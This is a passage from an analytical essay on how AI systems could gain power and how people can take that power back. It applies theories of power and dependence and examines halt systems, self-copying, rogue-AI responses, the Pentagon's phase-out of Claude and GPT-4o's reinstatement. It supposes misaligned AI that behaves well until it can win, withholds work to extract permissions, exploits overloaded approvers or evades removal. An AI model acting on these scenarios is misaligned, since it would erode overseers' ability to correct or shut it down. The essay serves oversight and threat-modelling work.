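| 0.1 | 0.2 | About 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | About 0.016 |
| 0.6 | About 0.087 | 0 |
| 0.7 | About 0.077 | About −0.013 |

At steady levels, one unit of capability supports k ÷ r units of position, and those support (k ÷ r) × (b ÷ d) units of capability. If the result is more than one, capability and position both keep growing. They level off when r × d equals b × k and shrink when r × d is larger. With the invented numbers, b × k is 0.06, so a drag (d) of 0.1 stops growth only if r is at least 0.6.

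Capability that a developer has already achieved doesn't usually disappear, so the drag makes more sense if C is a system's lead over the people and AI systems defending against it. Milder diminishing returns, where each extra unit of position adds slightly less capability than the last, can slow growth without ever stopping it.

The model also treats b as fixed, although a more capable system can do more of the research that its job allows. If b rises with capability, growth speeds up. Forecasters have found this hard to judge. Mowshowitz reports that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for a year for which METR estimated about 2 times.

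The rate of withdrawal probably isn't fixed either, because organisations that have come to depend on a system may be slower to take anything away from it. If this lowered r from 0.5 to 0.1 while the drag stayed at 0.1, growth would become about nine times as fast, even though the system was no better at attracting position.

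## Power as dependence, authority and structure

A list of an AI system's accounts and permissions doesn't show how much organisations depend on the system, which may make them slow to take any of those accounts or permissions away. The list can also make a system look more powerful than it is. For example, a payments system might move $10 billion a day, but only as its customers instruct. A system that ranks job applicants affects who gets hired even though it has no money. Political scientists, sociologists and economists met the same difficulty when they studied governments and companies, and several concluded that power lies in the relation between two parties rather than in what either owns.

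### Changing what people do

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that one party has power over another to the extent that it can change what the other does. A policeman who makes drivers turn off their usual route has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway. Dahl called resources the base of power and described the base as inert. A president's control over government jobs, for example, changes a senator's vote only if the president uses it, perhaps by promising somebody a judgeship.

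Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does it, if A acts) − P(B does it, if A doesn't)

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so Dahl's power over the student's reading is 0.98. Dahl limited his definition to people, partly to keep the subject manageable, but the calculation also applies to an AI system. Suppose a loan officer approves 80% of borderline applications that an AI system recommends, and 50% of similar ones without its advice. The system's power over those decisions is 0.3, and the bank could measure it by withholding the advice at random. If the officer would have made the same decisions anyway, the system has no power over them, even if it reads every application.

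Job titles can be as misleading about power as resources are. In another of Dahl's examples, the president of a company announces new policies and the top officials always comply, but the head of sales had suggested every policy beforehand. An AI adviser could have the same kind of influence. A dated record of who first proposed each policy would help reveal it, though an adviser that was good at predicting what the president wanted would leave a similar record.

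Dahl found no satisfactory way to combine different kinds of power into one score. He could get ten students to turn up for a Friday exam, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question of who had more power had no answer unless someone could make the two cases comparable. This is a problem for any formula that gives an AI system one number for strength, including the contest formulas above. A system might be able to stop a country's payments but have no influence over its army, and whether that is enough depends on what the system is trying to do.

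### What never comes up for decision

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power by keeping issues from being decided. They imagined a professor who objects to a university policy and plans to say so at a meeting, but stays silent. Anyone who studied only the votes would find no conflict. Similarly, a manager who asks an AI system for a shortlist of three suppliers out of forty may choose freely among the three without learning why the other thirty-seven were left out.

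Dahl's measure can handle this case if someone uses it to compare a supplier's chances of winning the contract when the supplier is on the shortlist and when it isn't. Bachrach and Baratz therefore mainly identify another place to apply the measure. An auditor who checks only the decisions that reach a person will miss much of what the system decides.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes went further and argued that power can shape what people want, so that they never have a grievance to raise. The academic website Social Theory Applied calls these the one-, two- and three-dimensional views of power. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, didn't do so until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation had kept the issue off Gary's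 agenda for years, with little need for the company to act.

Domination is hard to tell from ordinary persuasion. Lukes needs to know what people would have wanted if nobody had influenced them, which can rarely be observed. If an AI system uses accurate figures to convince a hospital that the system reduces waiting times, the hospital has simply learned something. The concern is greater when an organisation asks an AI system whether to rely on it more. An experiment could show whether the advice changed the organisation's decision, but not whether the change was against the organisation's interests.

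### Power as dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, explained where power over someone comes from. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B values what A provides and how much the alternatives cost, and falls as it becomes easier for B to get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson left the exact formula for research to settle, but a company could crudely estimate its dependence on an AI model by multiplying what it would lose each day without the model by the number of days it would need to replace it.

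Suppose two companies use equally capable models with the same permissions, and each would lose £50,000 a day without its model. The first can switch to another model in half a day, so losing its current one would cost it about £25,000. The second has built its records and procedures around its model and would need 300 days to switch, which would cost it £15 million. If each model refused to work until it got a new permission that its company considered a £1 million risk, only the second company would have a financial reason to give in.

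A rival model is a real alternative only if it wouldn't fail or refuse at the same time as the model it would replace, and if it has enough capacity for the companies that need to switch. If a thousand companies use one model and its rivals have room for a hundred of them, any one company can switch, but no more than a hundred can switch at once. Each company might truthfully report low dependence even though the economy as a whole is highly dependent.

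Dependence usually runs in both directions. A model that can run only on its developer's servers depends on the developer for its existence, which gives the developer a great deal of power over it. If the model found somewhere else to run, the developer would lose some of that power, even with the same servers and staff. *Actors and Systems* (Crozier and Friedberg, 1980) describes a similar change in the Church. Once a parish priest could leave the Church without suffering for it, his bishop lost much of his authority, although the bishop's formal position was the same.

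Emerson's rule implies four ways for a weaker party to restore the balance. People who depend on an AI system could want its services less, for instance by giving up instant replies at night, or they could find another supplier. They could also deny the system alternatives to relying on them, for example if cloud companies agreed not to host unauthorised copies. Finally, they could increase the system's interest in what they provide, which Emerson thought groups do by giving status to their most valued members. This last method would be the hardest to rely on with an AI, because people would have to know what it valued and be the only ones able to supply it.

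Emerson also described a response in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. This relieves the strain but doesn't restore the balance. For example, a company whose staff hate arguing with an AI system might decide that overruling it was never part of their job. The arguments would stop, but the company would be just as dependent as before.

### The maintenance workers

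The best-known study of this kind of power is of France's state tobacco monopoly. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the sociologist Michel Crozier describes factories where rules governed almost everything, including how people worked and, through seniority, which jobs they got. Superiors could do little to reward or punish their subordinates. But no rule could prevent the machines from breaking down, and only the maintenance workers, about a dozen in each workshop, could repair them.

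The production workers and their supervisors therefore needed the maintenance workers' goodwill. In the same study, Crozier reported that the maintenance workers didn't explain their repairs to anyone outside their group, and that blueprints and written instructions had disappeared from the plants. The lower supervisors, who ranked above the production workers but couldn't get a machine repaired, took little interest in their work and rarely held strong opinions about it.

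Crozier concluded that people gain power by controlling what remains uncertain in an organisation, and that they gain more when everything else is predictable. Experts are therefore most powerful in the most tightly regulated organisations, as long as nobody can reduce their own work to rules. That condition can change, and Chatzis's *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses (1945-75)* traces how French companies went about making maintenance more systematic.

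A company could recreate the dependence Crozier found in the tobacco factory by writing strict procedures for its staff and leaving an AI system to deal with every exception. The system might have a small budget and no authority, but the staff would need it whenever something unusual happened, even if it hid no blueprints. The result would be much the same if the system wrote most of the company's software and nobody else learned how the software worked. More rules might make this dependence worse, and Crozier found that bureaucracies respond to the failures of their rules by adding more.

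Crozier warned that the French character of his evidence, which came from two public organisations, limited his model. The maintenance workers were also a small group with a shared interest in keeping their secrets. Copies of an AI system might not have such an interest, and an employer can order the system to document its work, although somebody still has to read and understand the documentation.

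### The right to decide and the power to decide

Many companies rely on a person who has to approve an AI system's proposals. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) helps to work out how much that person controls by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but often know too little to do more than accept its proposals.

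In their model, a principal has formal authority over an agent, and the two have to choose one project from several that look alike. Some of the projects are so bad that anyone who can't tell them apart would rather do nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent suggests.
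- If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than nothing.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a human approver understands the choices 20% of the time (E = 0.2) and an AI system understands them 90% of the time (e = 0.9). The human decides 20% of cases, the AI decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and in the remaining 8% nobody acts. The AI chooses most of the projects that go ahead, even though the human approves all of them.

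How much this matters depends on how well their aims agree. Aghion and Tirole use α for the share of the principal's best result that she gets, on average, when the agent has his way. If her best project is worth B, keeping the right to overrule instead of giving it to the agent is worth:

E × e × (1 − α) × B

This leaves out the effort she puts in and assumes that what each side knows is the same in either case. If B is £100,000 and α is 0.5, the approver's right to overrule is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × £100,000 = £9,000 per decision. If she becomes so busy that she understands only 2% of the proposals, the right is worth £900, although her job description hasn't changed.

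The model also shows why an approver might stop checking. The approver's benefit from being more likely to be informed is proportional to (1 − αe) × B. If α is 0.9 and the AI's chance of being informed rises from 50% to 90%, that product falls from £55,000 to £19,000. The approver therefore has less reason to learn enough to disagree with a more capable AI. The insurer's earlier calculation gave a similar result for ordinary mistakes, but here the AI makes no mistakes and prefers something else.

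Aghion and Tirole identify several other things that shift real authority to the agent:

- **Overload** leaves the principal less time for each decision. They find that a company may even choose to overload its managers, because a manager with no time to interfere encourages subordinates to take the initiative.
- **Urgency** makes waiting expensive, so the principal investigates less. They suggest that an agent whose project is bad for the principal might benefit from proposing it late, though a wary principal could treat lateness as a warning.
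- **Shared responsibility** can lead each of several principals to leave the checking to the others.
- **Costly reversal** protects decisions that the agent has already started to carry out. If stopping a project costs £50,000, a principal who discovers that it is losing her £30,000 will let it continue.

A person who approves an AI's proposals keeps real authority when she has her own source of information, enough time to use it and an acceptable alternative to approving. In Aghion and Tirole's model, doing nothing is always safe. That assumption fits a company choosing an advertising campaign better than an operator who has two minutes to prevent a power cut. The approver can also refuse to approve anything until the AI gives her evidence she can check herself. Aghion and Tirole call such evidence hard information and note that even an uninformed principal can sometimes use her formal authority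 to demand it. For example, a computer-checked proof that a program can't leak passwords is hard information, unlike an assurance that the program is safe.

Two of the model's assumptions are too optimistic when the agent is a misaligned AI. The first is that the principal knows α, which measures how well the agent's aims agree with hers. A company can't look this up for an AI. If α is negative, the AI's favourite project is worse for the principal than doing nothing, so she is mistaken to approve projects she doesn't understand, but she may keep doing so because earlier ones went well. The second assumption is that everyone obeys when the principal overrules the agent. If an AI system controls the only means of carrying out an order to stop, formal authority over it is worth little.

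Measured behaviour gives some idea of E. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment had the final say over every command but caught only about one dangerous command in seven, so the agent had real authority over the rest.

### Structures and hubs

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished relational power, the kind Dahl defined, from structural power. In *States and Markets* (1988) she described structural power as the power "to decide how things shall be done". She found it in four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. For example, when a country whose currency is used in trade worldwide changes its banking rules, it affects companies in other countries, even if it demands nothing of them.

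An AI system could acquire structural power if others adapted to it. If most large employers used one model to screen applications, applicants would write their CVs to suit it and universities would teach them how. Smaller employers might then adopt the same model because the CVs they received already fitted it. The model would influence people who had never used it and had no contract with its developer.

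Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes two advantages that countries can gain from controlling the hubs of international networks. The panopticon effect is the ability to see what passes through the network, and the chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off from it. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, has been used in both ways. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union.

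A hub position gives an AI system more power than its jobs would give it separately. Suppose 1,000 companies trade with one another. A system that handles one company's orders can see that company's dealings with up to 999 others. A single system that handles every company's orders can see up to 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 trading relationships, and could delay the orders in any of them. A thousand copies of a model that never share information would do the same amount of work without this advantage.

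In the events that made SWIFT famous, the power went to the governments that could give it orders, and SWIFT itself gained little. Farrell and Newman stress that a government needs legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to exercise that authority, before it can use the hub against anyone. An AI system at a hub might likewise increase the power of its developer, or of the government that regulates the developer, without having any power of its own.

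Philosophers who apply theories of power to AI have mostly studied this human power. Seth Lazar argues in *Power and AI* (2022) that people use AI to exercise power over others by affecting their interests, limiting their options and shaping their beliefs and desires. He asks what such power is for, how people use it and whether they have the right to. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, he describes the "intermediary power" of systems that stand between people, such as those that decide whose posts others see. These systems can change a relationship between two people without giving an order to either.

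In *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022), Mark Coeckelbergh uses Faridun Sattarov's classification of power into four kinds: particular exercises of power, the capacity for them, power built into social systems, and power that shapes people themselves. Drawing on Michel Foucault, he suggests that people who are constantly measured begin to discipline themselves. A driver who knows that software scores every journey may brake more gently even if nobody looks at the scores. Latent takeover potential and Morriss's idea of ability both belong to the second kind, capacity, but the other kinds help explain why people might not resist a takeover attempt.

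None of these theories requires a third component beside capability and position, because position already includes trust and integration. The theories show why nobody can count trust and integration like money. Each theory identifies something that can change while the system's skills, accounts and permissions stay the same.

| Theory | What an auditor would examine | What could increase the system's power |
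|---|---|---|
| Dahl | Whether decisions differ when the system gives no advice | Staff start following advice they used to ignore |
| Bachrach and Baratz | Which options never reach a person | A manager stops asking for the full list |
| Lukes | Whether the system influenced people's wish to use it | People come to see its errors as normal |
| Emerson | How long it would take to replace the system | A rival supplier closes |
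| Crozier | Which problems only the system can solve | The last employee who understands the software retires |
| Aghion and Tirole | How often the approver understands a proposal | The approver's workload doubles |
| Strange | Who has to adapt to the system's way of working | Other companies adopt its format |
| Farrell and Newman | What passes through the system, and who can direct it | Two networks merge |

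### Structures are not agents

A structure such as a payment network or a file format can't deliberately take over anything, because it has no aims or plans. A system that can't try to do anything has no latent takeover potential, however many people depend on it.

But a structure can make success much easier for whoever comes to control it, whether that is a person, as it was with SWIFT, or a more capable AI that inherits the role, as a new model inherits ChatGPT's users. An auditor should therefore assess both what the current occupant can do in a role and what the most capable system likely to fill it could do there.

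AI also weakens the distinction between structures and agents. SWIFT's computers couldn't decide to disconnect a bank for reasons of their own. An AI agent running a similar network might be able to, if it had enough freedom in how it did the job. People can also lose control without any agent taking it, as in gradual disempowerment, though that would be different from a takeover.

### Dependence without bargaining

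A more difficult objection is that dependence gives no power to a system that never asks for anything. A town's complete dependence on a dam gives the dam no power, though the engineer who operates the floodgates might use that dependence to get what they want from the town.

Emerson would reply that power exists as a potential even when nobody uses it, and becomes visible only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse. This answers the objection for a system that could bargain but hasn't, but not for the dam, which can't make demands. An AI system is more like the engineer if it can choose to withhold its work and people can't restore the work without its cooperation. The tobacco company had no ready replacements for its maintenance workers. If an AI system's operator can start an obedient copy from stored files in ten minutes, the town still depends on the software, but no single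 copy has much bargaining power.

Dependence can still protect a system that has no bargaining power. Its owners may leave it running because stopping it would do them too much harm, much as Gary's politicians avoided confronting US Steel. *Power and luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2012) discusses the suggestion that people who benefit from such arrangements are lucky rather than powerful, since they "get what they want without trying". On this view, an AI system that nobody dares to switch off is also lucky rather than powerful.

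Luck of this sort lasts only as long as other people's reasons stay the same. If the owners found a cheap replacement, a lucky system would lose its place, while a powerful one could act to keep it. But luck might be enough for a system planning to take control, because its owners would need to hesitate only until it had acquired other means of defending itself. A threat would give them a reason to act before then.

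Threats also tend to reduce the dependence they rely on, because they encourage people to look for alternatives. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX to let European companies keep trading with Iran, but it completed one transaction and closed in 2023. People who discover how much they depend on a hub may therefore try to leave it and fail.

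## Which forms of position people can take back

Revocability is how quickly and completely people can take back a given part of an AI system's position, and how much they must give up to do so. A company can change a system's password in a minute, but if its staff have forgotten how to do the system's work, they may need years to relearn it.

Sometimes nobody can take back a position that an AI system has acquired, but more often somebody could and doesn't want to accept the consequences. The two cases can look the same from outside because the system stays in place in both. A scandal or a cheaper rival can change the mind of someone who is unwilling to act, but neither makes it possible to recall a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

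The times in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that the system doesn't resist.

| Position | Who can take it back | How fast | Main cost | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Whoever administers each account | Minutes | Work stops until someone else has access | The system has opened other accounts, or controls the administrator's |
| Funds | Banks, card issuers and courts | Minutes to days for a freeze, longer to recover payments | Legitimate payments stop too | The money has gone, or no bank controls it |
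| Computing power | The developer or the data centre's owner | Seconds to hours | Other work on the same machines may stop | Copies are running elsewhere |
| Official roles | A manager, a board or a legislature | A day for a manager, months for a law | Somebody else has to do the job | Staff keep following the system's advice |
| Stored copies | Whoever holds each copy | Minutes for each known copy | Usually little | Searchers miss one, or the weights are public |
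| User trust | Only the users themselves | Days after an obvious failure, otherwise perhaps years | People lose good advice if the system was sound | Nobody notices the errors, or users are attached to the system |
| Integration | The organisation that uses the system | Months to years | Replacement, retraining and lost output | No alternative exists, or nobody remembers how to do the work |
| Knowledge already spread | Nobody, though people can make some of it useless | Minutes for a leaked password, perhaps never for a published method | Changing whatever the knowledge gives access to | Too much depends on the thing that has to change |

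Even when a form of position is easy to take back, people may do so incompletely or too late. An agent with permission to create accounts may have opened five more for ordinary reasons by the time someone cancels the first, and some services keep a session open after the password changes. A bank can freeze an account soon after a phone call, but a purchasing agent that can spend $700,000 between weekly checks may have spent it before anyone calls.

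Spread knowledge is the only form of position in the table that nobody can take back, but people can often limit the damage. If an agent posts a password online, the company can change it. If the agent publishes a flaw in a widely used program, the developer can write a fix, although every user then has to install it.

The order in which people take back a system's position also matters. If the system holds an administrator's account, cancelling its other accounts first gives it time to recreate them. It is usually safer to stop the computers it runs on, then cancel its credentials, and then remove whatever else it holds. The organisation must be able to do without the system until the clean-up is finished.

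### Stopping the computers

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The company later set out its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. An earlier pause, announced in August, had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the August pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's next model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

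OpenAI has said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It now wants developers to agree on thresholds beyond which all of them would have to show that their safeguards are adequate. But the pauses applied to research, so no customer, such as a hospital or payroll office, lost a service or had to find a replacement. The same models would have been much harder to stop a year after release.

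In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central system for halting models. It covers every workload that runs a model in the company's research infrastructure, and it stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so a model couldn't gain time by disabling it. But any fault in the system can interrupt research, and staff who lose an afternoon's work to a false alarm may start asking for a way around it.

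The 35 seconds a halt takes are counted from when somebody decides to act. If a monitor takes ten minutes to notice a problem and the staff take half an hour to agree on what to do, the halt accounts for only about 1% of the delay. Clearer rules about who may use the switches could then help much more than faster switches would. Even 35 seconds is long enough for a model with an internet connection to send a password somewhere.

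Control Room is a tool for research. Halting ChatGPT would be a different sort of decision, because more than a billion people would notice.

### Copies out of reach

A halt system works only on computers that its owner controls. In tests, models have completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers. So far, though, most of the copies that a developer can't recall exist because people published models' weights for anyone to download.

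In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

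This warning combines two problems. The first is that nobody can ever remove a published model from the world. The second is that companies would have to stop relying on it. Any one company can delete its own copy in an afternoon if it has a replacement, so companies would spend the estimated years rebuilding products and finding out which suppliers use the model. The chairs' proposals mostly address the second problem, by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models as an alternative. Their estimate of "years" comes from people with a policy to promote, and the actual time would depend a lot on how many companies had to switch at once.

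One advantage of published weights for users is that the developer can't send new instructions to a model running on a company's own machines unless the company installs an update or connects the model to something the developer controls. The developer therefore loses most of its power to direct the copies, which makes them harder for anyone to coordinate, but also harder for a well-meaning developer to repair. The company still has to worry about flaws that were in the model when it arrived.

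The worst case is an AI that keeps running beyond its operator's reach and resists removal. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the policy institute RAND examined several drastic responses, including shutting down the internet worldwide and using other AI systems to hunt for the rogue one. He concluded that such measures would probably have limited effect and that some would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, address the earlier stages, when containment may still be possible. They recommend that governments and AI companies agree in advance on warning signs, who should alert whom, and how to contain a system.

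Both studies concern an event that has not happened, so nobody can check their conclusions against experience. Simple arithmetic supports the pessimism about late responses. If searchers have a 95% chance of finding each hidden copy, independently of the others, they have about a 60% chance of finding all of ten copies (0.95¹⁰), but only about a 0.6% chance of finding all of a hundred.

Even when people can't take back every copy of an AI system, they can still stop it from taking over, so it is worth taking back the other forms of position. A surviving copy may have no money, no working passwords and nobody who trusts it, and it needs a computer that somebody pays for. Until AI systems become self-sufficient, they also need people to keep the power stations running.

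### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense spent much of 2026 removing Anthropic's Claude from its systems. This is the most detailed public case of a large organisation reversing its integration of an AI system.

Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, after negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...*). The formal notice followed in early March. President Trump gave the military six months to phase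 Claude out (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

The deadline then moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, which meant September 2. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, her order covered key systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and only she could grant exemptions, for critical work with "no viable alternative". Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) that she issued an almost identical memo on April 2, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29.

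For the Pentagon, replacing Claude itself was easier than replacing what people had built around it. A source close to Palantir, the defence contractor that hosts Claude on secure networks, said it was "simple to swap out the models" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But a Reuters report that Air Force Times published in March 2026 said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven software, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Maven relied on prompts and workflows made with Claude Code. In the same report, Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's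 *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Many users didn't want to switch. One IT contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got people comfortable with AI. Some users were "slow-rolling" the change while they kept building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the dispute would end before the deadline, and others looked for a way to leave that would make it easy to return. Some complied at once, since "no one wants to end their career over this", and went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

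Office procedure used up much of the 180 days. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force issued its own order on May 21, 49 days after the April memo, although the order was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors is dated July 9, more than halfway through the 180 days, though some contractors had heard earlier. The contractors then had to find out where they used Claude. Software companies buy from one another, so a customer may not know that a program relies on an Anthropic model.

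By September 10 about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had moved "months ago". The removal ended in early October, about seven months after the March order, according to press reports. That was later than the first two deadlines, roughly on time for the third, and much faster than Saunders had estimated. Pressure from the top probably helped, as did OpenAI's decision to sign a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement.

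Michael had an interest in describing the change as a success. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok, from xAI, much faster. In March a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Both could be right, because the models changed a lot in six months. Another official told Vincent that twenty minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the missing features of the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, such as the ability to build agents, more than the models on it.

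None of these accounts describes any resistance by Claude. The delay came from integration, approval procedures and users' preferences. Rival models were also available, and by August 31 the portal offered Grok and ChatGPT as well as Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Emerson's rule, that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it, explains why these alternatives mattered. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models, and Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake.

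Seven months is therefore close to a best case in some respects. A model that wanted to stay would have had support from staff who already thought the order was stupid, and it could have helped them write their exemption requests. Claude's position was also limited. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent and had no connection to weapons. In other respects the case was unusually hard, because the country was at war and replacements had to pass security reviews that a bank or a retailer could skip.

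Removal can also introduce new mistakes. Kahn worried that people who had learned to watch for Claude's errors would keep watching for them and miss the different errors its replacement made. This problem is easy to overlook because it appears only after the old system is gone.

Claude didn't resist its removal, but Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled in the company's favour in the summer. On September 25, in a parallel case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to rehear the case. If the appeals court had also ruled for Anthropic, the Pentagon might have had to undo much of the removal. An AI system can therefore regain its position through its owner's legal rights, without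 doing anything itself.

The appeals court's reasoning raises another difficulty for revocation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A customer sees a supplier that can stop its model as a danger, while someone worried about takeover sees that supplier as one more party able to stop the model. A customer that insists on a model nobody outside can switch off depends less on its supplier, but it needs to be sure that it can switch the model off itself.

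### The return of GPT-4o

Users can also block the removal of a system that no organisation depends on. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built GPT-4o into their work, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, and this time did not bring it back. In *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT* (January 2026), the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that complaints from users who liked it had shaped the warmer style of later models. Users protested again, but two weeks' notice and a better substitute had made the change easier, and most people had already switched to other models.

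OpenAI was able to remove GPT-4o on both dates because it fully controlled the software. The newer model was better at most tasks, and GPT-4o had no part in the decision to bring it back. A fairly small group of attached users still got OpenAI to reverse the decision the first time, because they were easy to please and the company saw no great danger in doing so. It presumably would have refused if it had found that the model was stealing passwords. The case is good evidence that attachment can delay the removal of a system that looks harmless, but weak evidence about a dangerous one.

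An AI companion can also be harder to replace than the model in the Pentagon case. A military analyst needs correct summaries and can judge a new model by them, but someone who wants a particular companion may not accept even a more capable model as a substitute. Competition between suppliers therefore does less to make this kind of position revocable.

### When removal is worth the cost

An operator deciding whether to remove a system has to compare a fairly certain cost with an uncertain loss. Let q be the chance that the system will cause serious harm if it stays, L the size of the loss, and K the cost of removing it. If removal would prevent the harm, it pays when:

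q × L > K

If q is 1% and L is $500 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion. Removing the system then makes sense if it costs $1 billion but not if it costs $10 billion, even though the danger is the same. For the same L, an operator should remove the system once q passes 0.2% if removal costs $1 billion, but only once q passes 2% if it costs $10 billion.

All these numbers are invented, and q is the hardest to estimate. The decision depends on the operator's estimate of q, which tends to fall with every year that passes without an incident. If a misaligned system behaves well until it can win, its true q may be 10% while its operator estimates it at 0.1%.

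The inequality also assumes that whoever pays K would suffer all of L, but a company would usually suffer only part of it. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the economy $500 billion, and the company running the system would bear only 2% of that. The company's expected loss is $100 million, so it would refuse to spend $1 billion on removal, although the country would gain from it. This is an argument for letting a regulator order the removal, or for making the company liable for more of the damage.

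If removal has only a probability s of working, its expected benefit shrinks and the condition becomes s × q × L > K. The drastic measures in Vermeer's study do badly on this test because they might not work and their K would be very large. They could still be worth trying when q is close to 1 and L is vast, but it would be better to make the calculation before then.

Operators can remove part of a system's position and keep the rest. Suppose that removing a whole system would cost $10 billion, while cancelling its authority to make payments would cost $500 million and reduce q from 1% to 0.4%. Cancelling that authority saves 0.6% × $500 billion = $3 billion in expected losses, far more than it costs. An operator that considers only whether to keep the whole system will miss this option. The table of revocable positions is a reasonable place to look for others like it. Permissions usually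 cost less to remove than integration.

### How willingness runs out

Organisations become more dependent on a system as they build more around it and lose the people who used to do its work. Suppose K starts at $1 billion and grows by 50% a year, while L stays at $500 billion.

| Year | Cost of removal, K | Smallest q at which removal pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| 2 | $2.25 billion | 0.45% |
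| 4 | $5.1 billion | About 1% |
| 6 | $11.4 billion | About 2.3% |
| 8 | $25.6 billion | About 5.1% |

An operator that puts q at 1% would remove the system in any of the first three years but not from year 4 onwards. The off switch works as well in year 8 as on the first day. Suppose the last employees who could do the work by hand retire in year 12, and the operator can't function without the system after that. In the eight years before then, the operator could have removed the system but didn't want to.

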